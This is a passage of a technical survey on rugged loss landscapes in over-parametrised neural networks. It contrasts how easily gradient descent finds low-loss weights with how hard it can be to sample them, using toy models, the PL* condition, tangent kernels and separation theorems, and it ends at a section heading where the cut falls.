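# Rugged loss landscapes in over-parametrised neural networks and their effect on training and on sampling

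## Training and sampling as two tasks on one loss surface

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of them. Training means choosing the weights so that the network's outputs match a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target output. The training loss measures the mismatch as a single number. The square loss, for instance, is the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets, and it is zero when the fit is exact. Every setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. The loss gives each point a height, and the resulting surface is the loss landscape.

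Gradient descent moves over this surface in small downhill steps. At weights w, it computes the gradient ∇L(w), which points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, or learning rate. As the steps shrink, the path approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which is easier to analyse. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. This makes the path noisier, but each step takes much less computation.

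A landscape is rugged if it has many minima separated by barriers of higher loss. In practice, gradient descent usually trains networks to low loss in a reasonable time, although ruggedness ought to make this difficult because a downhill method stops in whichever minimum it enters. Part of the usual explanation is that the networks are over-parametrised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat the fit as a system of n equations, one per example, in m unknown weights. When m is larger than n, the exact solutions generically form continuous curved surfaces of dimension m − n, with no isolated points. These solutions make up the zero-loss set, a term that in practice also covers weights whose loss is below some small tolerance.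 The constraint density, α, is the number of examples per weight. When α grows past the interpolation threshold, training can no longer bring the training error to zero.

Training needs to find only one weight setting with low loss. Sampling means drawing weight settings at random so that every region appears in the proportion given by a stated target distribution. The claim at issue is that a rugged, over-parametrised landscape can make training easy but sampling very hard. There is evidence on both sides even within one model. Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, found that near the interpolation threshold the low-loss region of a small network has spikes that help gradient descent and can trap samplers, whereas with many spare weights the region is flat and easy to sample.

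### Two weights and one example

The smallest network that shows the difference has two weights, a and b, and turns an input x into the output abx. For a single example with input 1 and target 1, the loss is L = (ab − 1)². There are two unknowns and one equation, so the zero-loss set should have dimension one. It is the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

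Under gradient flow the weights obey

da/dt = 2(1 − ab)b and db/dt = 2(1 − ab)a.

Multiplying the first equation by a and the second by b makes their right-hand sides equal, so a² − b² stays constant. Adding the two equations gives d(a + b)/dt = 2(1 − ab)(a + b), so a + b can grow or shrink but cannot change sign. The sign of a + b therefore determines which branch training ends on, and the value of a² − b² determines the point on that branch. Training from (1, −0.5) ends near (1.20, 0.83), while training from (0.5, −1) ends near (−0.83, −1.20), on the other branch. Training fails only from starts where a + b is exactly zero. These starts lead to the origin, a saddle point with loss 1, where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. A random start has probability zero of lying exactly on the line a + b = 0.

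Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a more general version, with a vector of input weights in place of b, and found the same two-branched hyperbola of minima, conserved difference of squares, and convergence to a global minimum from all but a negligible set of starting points. With finite steps, the difference of squares is only approximately conserved. In the two-weight example, each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4η²L. This factor is very close to 1 for small steps and tends to 1 as the loss vanishes, so the endpoint still depends on the starting point.

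Here the dependence does no harm, because both branches fit the data equally well. In other small networks it can block training. In *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. Gradient flow conserves a quantity for each unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights. If the network has a single output and this quantity is negative, the unit's outgoing weight can never change sign. They trained a network with two hidden units to learn −(x₁ + x₂), which requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both outgoing weights started positive and both conserved quantities were negative, training stalled at a poor fit. When one quantity was positive, that unit's outgoing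 weight changed sign and the network learned the function. Under common initialisation schemes, such stuck units become very unlikely as the input dimension and the number of hidden units grow, so this mainly affects small networks.

### What a sampler has to do

A sampler needs a target distribution, and the usual choice is the Gibbs distribution from statistical physics. It gives weights w a probability density proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where T is the temperature. At high temperature the loss has little effect on the density, and as T falls the probability concentrates near the zero-loss set.

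Bayesian statistics leads to the same formula. It starts with a prior, a distribution over weights that expresses what is plausible before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability that each weight setting gives to the data. Normalising the product gives the posterior. This is the prior times a Gibbs distribution, and the noise in the data sets the temperature. Suppose the target 1 in the example is the average of 40 readings, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The probability of that average is then proportional to exp(−20(ab − 1)²), so T = 0.05. More readings would lower T.

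Nobody knows how to sample directly from such a distribution for a large network. The standard substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which runs a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is the target. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. One version of MCMC, the Metropolis rule, proposes a small random move and accepts it if the loss falls. If the loss rises by ΔL, it accepts the move with probability exp(−ΔL/T). Another version, Langevin dynamics, takes gradient steps and adds random noise whose size depends on T. The chain's approach to its target distribution is called mixing, and the time this takes is the mixing time. Equilibration means running the chain until its state no longer depends on where it started. Gradient flow in the two-weight example never equilibrates in this sense, because the sign of a + b and the value of a²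 − b² never change.

With any prior that treats (a, b) and (−a, −b) alike, each branch of the hyperbola holds half of the probability, so a chain that starts on the positive branch must spend half its time on the negative one. Every continuous route between them crosses ab = 0, where the loss is 1. This is an energy barrier, the extra loss that a path must climb to get from one low-loss region to another, and its lowest pass is the origin. At T = 0.05 the Gibbs density at the origin is lower than on the hyperbola by a factor of exp(20), or about 5 × 10⁸, and the waiting time for a crossing grows by roughly the same factor. The density factor falls to about 150 at T = 0.2 and to 2.7 at T = 1, where the barrier hardly slows the chain. Temperature matters far more than the prior, since the density of a standard Gaussian prior is higher at the origin than at (1, 1) by only a factor of e.

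A better sampler does not necessarily solve this problem. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the weights a random momentum and follows the motion of a frictionless ball over the surface, which allows much longer moves than a random walk. But to get from zero loss over a barrier of height 1, the ball needs a kinetic energy of at least 1. With two weights of unit mass, the chance of drawing that much at temperature T is exp(−1/T), so at T = 0.05 it is again exp(−20). A move that jumps straight from (a, b) to (−a, −b) does work, because the loss is the same at both ends and the Metropolis rule always accepts the jump. This requires knowing in advance where the other region is. In the example we can find it by symmetry, but a large network may have low-loss regions that no known symmetry connects.

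The only stationary points of the two-weight landscape are the solutions and the saddle, so it has no bad minima. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) reports that this is generally true of networks without nonlinear units. Training needs a landscape without bad minima, but such a landscape may still have barriers between its good minima.

### Three different targets

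Discussions of "sampling the solutions" often run together three distributions that can differ a good deal in how hard they are to reach.

One way to sample is to draw uniformly from the solutions. Zambon and colleagues call a solution typical if it comes from the flat measure over all solutions. For a classifier that only has to put each training example in the right class, the solutions fill a region with positive volume, so a uniform draw is well defined once the size of the weights is limited. Zambon and colleagues add that a solution found by minimising some other loss, such as the commonly used cross-entropy, is atypical. With the square loss, the solutions form a surface without volume, and "uniform" can mean different distributions. In the two-weight example, one could give equal probability to equal lengths of the hyperbola, or draw uniformly from the strip around it where L is below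 some small ε and let ε shrink. The strip's width at (a, b) is proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), so the second choice favours the neighbourhoods of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the valley is widest.

At low temperature, the Gibbs distribution concentrates in the low-loss strip, and its weight per unit length along one branch of the hyperbola varies with the width of the valley. This qualifies an argument by beren, a writer on LessWrong, that training first converges to "somewhere on this manifold" of solutions and that SGD then diffuses slowly across it. Beren concludes that the long-run distribution over the manifold is uniform if the manifold is connected and the noise is the same in all directions. Both conditions can hold on one branch of the hyperbola without making the Gibbs weight uniform.

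Both constructions also give infinite totals, because the branches extend to infinity. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) found the same problem in real networks in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. Some image pixels were never used in their validation set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting behaviour on that set, and the low-loss neighbourhood had infinite volume. They measured volume under a Gaussian distribution instead, which amounts to choosing a prior.

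The second target, the posterior over weights, includes a prior. In the example, a symmetric prior makes the posterior mean of the weight *a* exactly zero. A chain that never leaves the positive branch would instead give a mean of about 1.1 (for a standard Gaussian prior at low temperature), and nothing in its output would reveal the error.

The third target is the posterior over predictions. It is a distribution over function space, the space of input-output behaviours, where weight settings that compute the same function count as one. The two-weight network's output depends only on the product ab, which has the same distribution on both branches. The chain therefore gives the correct distribution for every prediction, even though its samples of a were badly unrepresentative, and the barrier of exp(20) has no effect on the accuracy of the predictions.

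Real networks have many such copies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the transformations of the weights that leave a network's function unchanged. These include reordering the units of a hidden layer and, if the units apply the tanh function, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions of a generic solution. The survey notes that these duplicates impair the mixing of Markov chains, and that some researchers remove them by mapping equivalent weight settings to one standard representative. A chain trapped by barriers may still predict correctly if it misses only copies, but its predictions will be wrong if it misses solutions that behave differently on new inputs.

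### A second unit removes the barrier

Now let the network have M hidden units, each with its own pair of weights, so that the output is (a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M)x. The loss is the square of a₁b₁ + … + a_M b_M − 1. Write a and b for the two lists of weights, and substitute u = a + b and v = a − b. Since |u|² − |v|² is four times the sum of products, the zero-loss set becomes

|u|² − |v|² = 4.

For any v, u must have length √(4 + |v|²), which is at least 2. With M = 1, u is a single number, and the two branches are u ≥ 2 and u ≤ −2. With M ≥ 2, u is a vector that can turn from any direction to its opposite without changing length, so the set is connected.

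Adding a second unit removes the barrier of height 1 between the first unit's weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at any temperature. To see this, take M = 2 and set a₁ = b₁ = cos θ and a₂ = b₂ = sin θ. The sum of products is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so the loss is zero for every θ. As θ goes from 0 to π, the first unit's weights go from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). They pass through (0, 0) at the halfway point, where the second unit supplies the whole product.

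Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, used this sum-of-products network with Gaussian priors as their introductory example. They plotted the posterior of one unit's two weights, which had a butterfly shape for M = 1, with a wing for each branch, and became rounder and more like the prior as M grew. If the products must sum to β, each unit contributes β/M on average, so the covariance between its two weights shrinks as M grows and the weights become less constrained.

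Whether separate minima are connected depends on having a spare hidden unit, which width alone does not guarantee. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues showed in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) that when a task needs every hidden unit of a two-layer linear network, the zero-loss set has exactly two disconnected pieces, however wide the network is. For nonlinear networks, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding one extra neuron per layer joins separate minima into one set. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on large weights.

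Mode connectivity is the existence of low-loss paths between separately trained networks. It is called linear if the path is straight, which is a much stronger condition. Linear connectivity fails even on one branch of the original hyperbola, where (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss but their midpoint has a loss of about 0.32.

Even when the low-loss region is connected, training does not sample from it. With M units, gradient flow changes the lengths of u and v but not their directions, so the endpoint still depends on the starting point. Connectedness also does not guarantee that a Markov chain mixes quickly. The chain has a surface of dimension 2M − 1 to explore, and in other networks the low-loss region may narrow to passages that a random process seldom finds, which is called an entropic barrier.

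### Why anyone wants samples

The oldest reason for sampling is to estimate uncertainty. Samples from the posterior give a range of predictions for each input, instead of the single prediction a trained network gives. In the two-weight example at T = 0.05, the product ab varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. At the input x = 10, the samples' predictions therefore spread over roughly 10 ± 1.6, while a single trained network outputs 10. Networks that use a distribution over their weights for this purpose are called Bayesian neural networks.

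Sampling can also measure how much of weight space a kind of solution occupies. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested how well a random network with zero training error would do on new data. For image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, they used a Monte Carlo method that counts weight settings by their training and test accuracy. Networks trained by gradient descent generally did better than random solutions, by a margin that shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. Guessing weights until some fit is infeasible for larger models. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random draw from the initialisation distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has about a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving like the trained model.

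The third use of posterior sampling is to predict which solution training will find. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the probability of a posterior sample landing near a given minimum is proportional to the posterior mass around it, so a broad minimum can be more likely than a deeper but narrower one. If training reached solutions with similar probabilities, the posterior would predict its results. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020) compared how often SGD arrived at particular functions with estimates of their posterior probability. The two were strongly correlated, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as the batch size. The study approximated the posterior probabilities with Gaussian processes, a simpler statistical model, rather than estimating them from equilibrated chains. *Zero Generalization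 Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) also cites evidence that SGD behaves like a uniform draw from the solutions.

In the two-weight network, such agreement can arise without any mixing. If the starting weights come from a symmetric distribution, a + b is positive half the time, so many independent training runs divide evenly between the branches, which is the correct posterior proportion, even though no run crosses the barrier. Along each branch, however, the starting values of a² − b² determine the distribution of endpoints, which generally differs from the posterior.

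## Theorems on gradient descent in over-parametrised networks

A few lines of algebra show that training the two-weight network succeeds from almost every starting point. Proofs for large networks need stronger assumptions, chiefly that the width, the number of units in a hidden layer, is very large. These proofs begin with the shape of the zero-loss set.

### The dimension of the zero-loss set

Let F(w) denote a network's outputs on the n training examples and y the targets, so that a solution is a setting of the m weights that satisfies F(w) = y, a system of n equations in m unknowns. In *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that if m is larger than n, the inputs are distinct and the outputs vary smoothly with the weights, then the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension m − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to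 the targets. Cooper uses n for the number of weights and d for the number of examples, so the dimension in the paper is n − d.

The proof uses the regular value theorem. A list of targets y is a regular value of F if, at every solution, the n outputs have linearly independent gradients, so that a small change of the weights can move the outputs in any direction. Each equation then removes one dimension, and the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension m − n. The given y may not be a regular value, but by Sard's theorem the lists of targets that are not regular values have zero volume. There is therefore a regular value within any distance ε of y, and Cooper replaces y with it. The two-weight network shows why this change is needed. With target 0, the solutions of ab = 0 are two lines that cross at the origin, while any other target, however small, gives a smooth hyperbola.

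The architecture determines whether any solutions exist. Cooper proves that they exist if the last hidden layer has at least n units and each unit's activation function (the nonlinear function it applies to its input) is zero for negative inputs and increases for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line on which they are distinct, and sets the units' thresholds between successive inputs. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second only the first two, and so on, so the output weights can fit the examples one at a time.

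Cooper also describes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures in a set of perpendicular directions. At a solution where the gradients are independent, n eigenvalues are positive and m − n are zero, so the loss curves upwards in the n directions that lead away from the surface and is flat in the m − n directions along it.

Liao and Poggio (2017), in *Theory of Deep Learning II*, had reached the same count by replacing ReLU units with polynomial ones and finding the dimension of the solution set of the resulting polynomial equations. Their argument allows complex solutions, so it does not guarantee real ones. Their image classifier had 188,810 weights and 50,000 training images, so with one equation per image, the zero-loss set would have dimension 138,810. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a network with c outputs has to satisfy c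 equations per example. With ten classes, matching every target output would take 500,000 equations, more than the network has weights. Classification is less demanding, because the correct class only needs the largest output.

### No convexity, even next to a solution

Liu and colleagues show that the loss landscape of an over-parametrised model is not generally convex around its minima, so local convexity cannot explain why training succeeds. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck. Local convexity could therefore explain successful training that starts close enough to a minimum in under-parametrised models. Their landscapes are usually convex around their minima, which are typically isolated points with positive curvature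 in every direction.

Their geometric argument starts from the fact that the minima of a convex function form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The zero-loss set of a nonlinear network is generally curved, so a segment between two nearby solutions leaves the set and crosses weights with positive loss. This happens in any neighbourhood, however small, so the loss is generally not convex even locally.

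The same conclusion follows from the Hessian. For the square loss L = ½|F(w) − y|², the Hessian is JᵀJ plus an error term, where J is the n × m matrix of first derivatives of the outputs. The error term is the sum of the outputs' Hessians, each multiplied by the error on that example. JᵀJ contributes no curvature in at least m − n directions, so only the error term matters there. The errors change sign from one side of the zero-loss set to the other, and on at least one side they produce negative curvature. (The proof assumes that the Hessian of at least one output has rank above 2n.) For the loss (ab − 1)², the smallest curvature is 0 at the solution (1, 1) and about −0.04 at (1.01, 1.01).

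*Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) draws the same conclusion from Cooper's theorem and adds that the curvature of the solution set partly explains why different initialisations lead to different solutions. Adding weights beyond the interpolation threshold thus destroys local convexity but generally makes training easier, so convexity cannot explain why training works.

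### The PL* condition

Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a condition on the slope of the loss. The loss satisfies the PL* condition on a region, with constant μ > 0, if

½|∇L(w)|² ≥ μL(w)

at every point w of the region. The letters stand for Boris Polyak and Stanisław Łojasiewicz, who published related inequalities in 1963. Under this condition the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddle points or local minima of positive loss. Valleys may still bend, and the curvature may be negative.

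The condition makes gradient descent converge quickly. Let β be the smoothness constant, an upper bound on the curvature of the loss in the region, and set the learning rate to 1/β. If the surface had no curvature, one step would lower the loss by |∇L|²/β. Curvature can cancel at most half of this, so

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − |∇L(wₜ)|²/(2β) ≤ (1 − μ/β) L(wₜ),

where the last inequality is the PL* condition. After t steps the loss is at most (1 − μ/β)ᵗ times its starting value.

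If μ/β = 0.01, each step removes at least 1% of the remaining loss. At most 0.99ᵗ of the initial loss remains after t steps, so a million-fold reduction takes at most ln(10⁶)/(−ln 0.99), or about 1,375, steps, and another million-fold reduction takes at most another 1,375. If the ratio is 0.001, a million-fold reduction takes at most about 13,800 steps. The number of weights affects these bounds only through μ and β.

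It remains to show that the path stays where the condition holds. For a non-negative loss with smoothness constant β, the gradient is never longer than √(2βL), so the steps shrink geometrically along with the loss. Their lengths add up to at most

R = 2√(2βL(w₀))/μ,

where w₀ is the starting point. If the PL* condition holds throughout the ball of radius R around w₀, the path can never leave the ball and must converge to a point of zero loss inside it. The theorem therefore does not have to assume that a solution exists. The ball can be large: for β = 1, a starting loss of 1 and μ = 0.01, its radius is about 283. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for SGD, in which the loss falls geometrically on average. The radius in that proof grows with the number of examples and with the inverse of the failure probability one is willing to accept.

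### The tangent kernel and why width helps

To check the PL* condition for a network, one looks at its tangent kernel, K(w) = JJᵀ. This is an n × n matrix with a row and a column for each training example. The entry for two examples is the inner product of their outputs' gradients, which measures how far a gradient step that changes one output also changes the other. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(F − y), so

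½|∇L|² = ½(F − y)ᵀK(F − y) ≥ λ·½|F − y|² = λL,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The PL* condition therefore holds wherever λ is at least μ.

If λ is zero, there is some combination of errors that a small change in the weights cannot reduce. When a network has fewer weights than examples, λ is zero everywhere, because the rank of K is at most m, the number of weights. With more weights than examples, λ is generically zero only on a set of dimension n − 1 in weight space, where n is the number of examples. For the loss (ab − 1)², the kernel is the single number a² + b², which is zero only at the saddle, a = b = 0.

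Spare weights also lower the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Liu and colleagues illustrate this by replacing J with a random Gaussian matrix and bounding the average logarithm of the condition number. With 1,000 examples, the bound corresponds to a condition number of about 4 × 10⁷ for 1,001 weights and about 600 for 2,000 weights.

The convergence proof needs λ to stay positive over a whole ball. If a network's output is the sum of the contributions of k units, each with its own weights, divided by √k, then the second derivatives of the output link only weights that belong to the same unit. The greatest curvature of the output is therefore at most that of a single unit divided by √k. This bound shrinks as the width k grows, but the entries of the kernel do not, because they are averages over the units. In a very wide network, the output is therefore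 almost linear in the weights over any ball of fixed radius, and the kernel hardly changes there. At a random start, λ is positive with high probability if the inputs are not degenerate (no two parallel, for instance), and a large enough width keeps it positive throughout the ball.

An almost constant kernel is sufficient for the PL* condition but not necessary. If the network applies a further nonlinear function to its output, the kernel can change considerably during training, but Liu and colleagues show that the condition still holds as long as the slope of that function stays away from zero.

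### How wide the proofs need a network to be

*Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) gave an early proof of this kind for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. While λ stays above half its initial value, the squared error falls exponentially and each unit's weights move a distance of at most order 1/√width. If the network is wide enough, these movements are too small to halve λ, so the error keeps falling exponentially throughout training.

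The required width is enormous. The version in *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) requires more than about 23,000 × n⁶/(λ⁴δ³) units, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Even with λ and δ set generously to 1, training on 1,000 examples would require more than 10²² units. A bound in the review by E and colleagues also grows at least as n⁶. It is proportional to n²/λ⁴, but its λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel divided by n, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The bound of Liu and colleagues grows only linearly with n but very steeply as μ falls. With two hidden layers it contains the factor μ⁻¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ for μ = 0.1.

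Later work greatly reduced these numbers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) credits Oymak and Soltanolkotabi with a proof that requires the square root of the number of weights to exceed the number of examples. For 50,000 images that means 2.5 billion weights, but Liao and Poggio trained a network with only 188,810 weights on that many images and encountered no local minima. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) proves that the kernel is well conditioned when the last two layers have about as many weights between them as there are examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no smaller order would suffice. A convergence proof also has to control how the kernel changes during training.

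*A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that most proofs of geometric convergence still make strong assumptions about the width, the step size, the starting weights or the loss function. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) drops the assumption that the weights barely move, and needs only one layer near the output to be wider than the number of examples times a dimension d. However, it guarantees only that training comes close to some stationary point. It shows separately that exact stationary points are global minima unless they belong to an exceptional "bad set".

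Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, instead check whether the assumptions hold while a network of ordinary size trains. In their theorem, μ is the kernel's smallest eigenvalue at initialisation minus the most it can fall within the region, and they assume that training stays inside that region. When they trained a network of width 1,024 on images of handwritten digits, it left the region at a learning rate of 0.001. Halving the rate cut the distance the weights travelled from 1.870 to 0.158 and restored the conditions of the theorem. The result depends on the step size as well as the landscape. They present it as a sufficient condition for fast training and do not claim that it explains fast training in general.

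Liu and colleagues observe a further gap for the largest models: those with billions of weights often train on equally large datasets, so an exact fit may not exist. They propose a weaker condition that requires the PL* inequality only where the loss is above some ε. Under this condition, gradient descent reduces the loss geometrically until it reaches ε. They conjecture, but do not prove, that many large models stay in such a region until practitioners stop training. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) assumes a layer-by-layer version of such a condition to derive convergence rates for Gluon, a newer optimiser.

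### Bad local minima in wide networks

None of this rules out local minima with positive loss elsewhere in weight space. Researchers long accepted a theorem that networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (which apply a smooth S-shaped function) have no such minima if they have at least as many hidden units as training examples. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, showed that this theorem is false. They had first conjectured something similar and proved it for one and two training examples. When the proof failed for three, they looked for counterexamples and found a general way to construct them.

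Their results differ in the data they cover:

| Activation | Network | Inputs | Targets for which bad minima exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most smooth functions, including sigmoid and tanh | Any depth; any width with at least two units in the last hidden layer | Generic, with dimension below about √n | Some specially chosen targets, with zero volume |
| Sigmoid | One hidden layer with at least n units | Generic single numbers, at least five of them | A set with positive volume |
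| ReLU and similar functions | Wide, multi-layer networks included | Generic | Generic |

*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviews proofs of a weaker guarantee for wide networks, that the landscape has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least n units. A bad basin is a bounded set of weights that contains no global minimum and has higher loss all around it. Any bad local minima in such networks must therefore lie on flat plateaus from which some path reaches lower loss without the loss first rising. Bad basins can exist when the last hidden layer has n − 1 units.

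Even with a single unit, a loss landscape can have bad local minima but no bad basin. Sun and colleagues take one example with input 1 and target 1, and a network with output vφ(w), where φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8. The loss is (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)². Every point with w = 1 and v > 0 is a local minimum with loss 1, because the bracket cannot be smaller than 1 when v is positive. But the loss is constant along the line w = 1, so a path can follow this line to negative v and from there descend to zero loss.

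Training can fail even without a bad basin. In this example, gradient flow conserves (w − 1)² − 2v². If v starts positive and this quantity starts negative, v can never reach zero, and training ends on the plateau with loss 1. About 30% of starting points spread evenly in all directions around (v, w) = (0, 1) end this way. Noise helps because v falls whenever w differs from 1, so random changes to w gradually move the weights off the plateau.

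The bad minima are nevertheless compatible with the convergence theorems. At a stationary point the gradient Jᵀ(F − y) is zero, so if the loss is positive, K sends the nonzero error vector F − y to zero. Every bad minimum therefore lies where λ = 0, outside any region where the PL* condition holds. (On the plateau in the example, both derivatives of the output vanish.) The convergence theorems show that, for a wide enough network, a random start is very likely to have a large ball around it that contains no points with λ = 0, and the path from that start never meets a bad minimum.

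Sun and colleagues call this avoidance, and distinguish it from escape, in which training may enter a bad region but gets out again. They conjecture that avoidance also explains training at practical widths, with bad regions taking up only a small share of the possible starting points, but no one had proved this when they wrote. E and colleagues also list the size of the basins of attraction of bad minima as an open question, and cite evidence that small two-layer ReLU networks are likely to end in bad minima and that over-parametrisation helps to avoid them. At least for nonlinear networks, successful training therefore depends on how often training starts in a place from which it would reach a bad minimum, rather than on bad minima being absent.

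### What a guarantee for one path leaves open

The convergence theorems describe a single path from a starting point to a nearby solution. If two landscapes are identical inside the ball and completely different outside it, gradient descent takes the same path in both, with the same guarantee, but their Gibbs distributions may have almost nothing in common. For example, the ball might contain most of the low-loss volume in one landscape and a negligible fraction in the other. Cooper's theorem covers the whole zero-loss set but gives only its dimension, not the number of pieces, their sizes or how narrow the passages between them may be.

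Even inside the ball, a fast rate of training barely constrains the probabilities that a sampler needs. At low temperature, and before any prior, the Gibbs weight per unit area of the zero-loss surface is proportional to 1/√det K(w), where det K is the product of all n eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. The PL* condition bounds only the smallest of them. With μ/β = 0.01, the eigenvalues at a solution can lie anywhere between μ and 100μ. For 1,000 examples, the rate of 1,375 steps per million-fold reduction in the loss is therefore compatible with two solutions whose Gibbs weights differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, though the difference may be far smaller in actual networks.

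Adding noise to the gradient steps does not remove this limitation. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) applies the local condition for wide networks to Langevin dynamics, but only over a finite time interval. At any fixed positive temperature, the noise eventually carries the process out of any given ball, and a sampler must then visit the regions outside it in the right proportions.

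## Theorems that separate finding a solution from sampling solutions

The convergence theorems don't show whether sampling is harder than training or only harder to analyse. Other theorems prove that some families of loss functions are easy to minimise but hard to sample, and that for other families the reverse holds, so neither task is harder in general.

### Convex losses, where the tasks are equivalent

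For a convex loss on a convex region, an efficient method for minimising the loss gives an efficient method for sampling, and vice versa. A sampler that works at low temperatures also minimises, because the Gibbs distribution concentrates near the minimum as the temperature falls. Talwar (2019), in *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization*, studies the non-convex case.

Talwar works with λ = 1/T and calculates how large λ must be. Suppose the loss has slope at most 1 on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and at least half of the samples should come within ε of the minimum. Then it is enough that

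λ ≥ (2d ln(4/ε) + 2 ln 2)/ε.

For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 17,600. Multiplying a convex loss by 17,600 leaves it convex, so a method that can sample from every convex loss also works at this temperature. Non-convex families are usually defined with a limit on the slope or curvature, and multiplying by λ breaks that limit. A sampler for such a family can therefore be fast at high temperature but useless at the low temperatures needed for minimisation.

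### Easy to sample, hard to minimise

If a function f on the unit ball has slope at most 1, its value is always within 1 of its value at the centre, f(0). Talwar's sampler draws a point x uniformly from the ball, keeps it with probability exp(−λ(f(x) − f(0) + 1)), and otherwise draws again. The points it keeps follow the Gibbs distribution exactly. It keeps each draw with probability at least exp(−2λ), so at λ = 1 it needs at most about 7.4 draws on average, whatever the dimension.

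Minimising these functions can take exponentially long. Let f be zero everywhere except in a cone-shaped pit of radius 0.1 and depth 0.1. In 100 dimensions the pit takes up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, and outside it f and its derivatives give no clue to where it is. Talwar proves that an algorithm that examines fewer than 5¹⁰⁰ points, about 8 × 10⁶⁹, almost always fails to get within 0.05 of the minimum. The sampler also misses the pit, but this hardly matters at λ = 1 because the pit holds almost none of the probability. It could hold a sizeable share only if λ were above about 2,300.

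Ma, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, had already proved a separation in this direction for Langevin dynamics. The losses they consider may have many minima inside a ball of radius R, but outside it they curve upwards in every direction at a rate of at least m. The magnitude of the curvature never exceeds L. At T = 1, the number of steps Langevin dynamics needs to get within a fixed distance of its target distribution grows only slightly faster than linearly with the dimension d. But for the worst loss in the family, any optimization algorithm that uses only function values and derivatives needs on the order of (LR²/ε)^(d/2) steps to get within ε of the minimum.

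The proof resembles the convergence argument for gradient descent. The PL* condition bounds the loss by a squared gradient, and a log-Sobolev inequality similarly bounds the gap between the chain's current distribution and its target by an averaged squared gradient. The inequality makes the gap shrink exponentially for the continuous-time process, at a rate of at least m·exp(−16LR²).

That exponential factor comes from non-convexity. The bound for the simplest Langevin algorithm contains exp(32LR²), which is about 8 × 10¹³ when LR² = 1. Cooling makes the factor much larger, because dividing the loss by T also divides L by T. Ma and colleagues point out that minimising by cooling requires λ to be of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which makes the sampling time exponential in d.

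Both examples make minimisation hard by confining the global minimum to one tiny region. An over-parametrised network has a large zero-loss set, so training it does not resemble a search for one such region. The opposite separation, where finding a solution is easy but sampling solutions is hard, is more relevant to these networks.

### Easy to minimise, hard to sample

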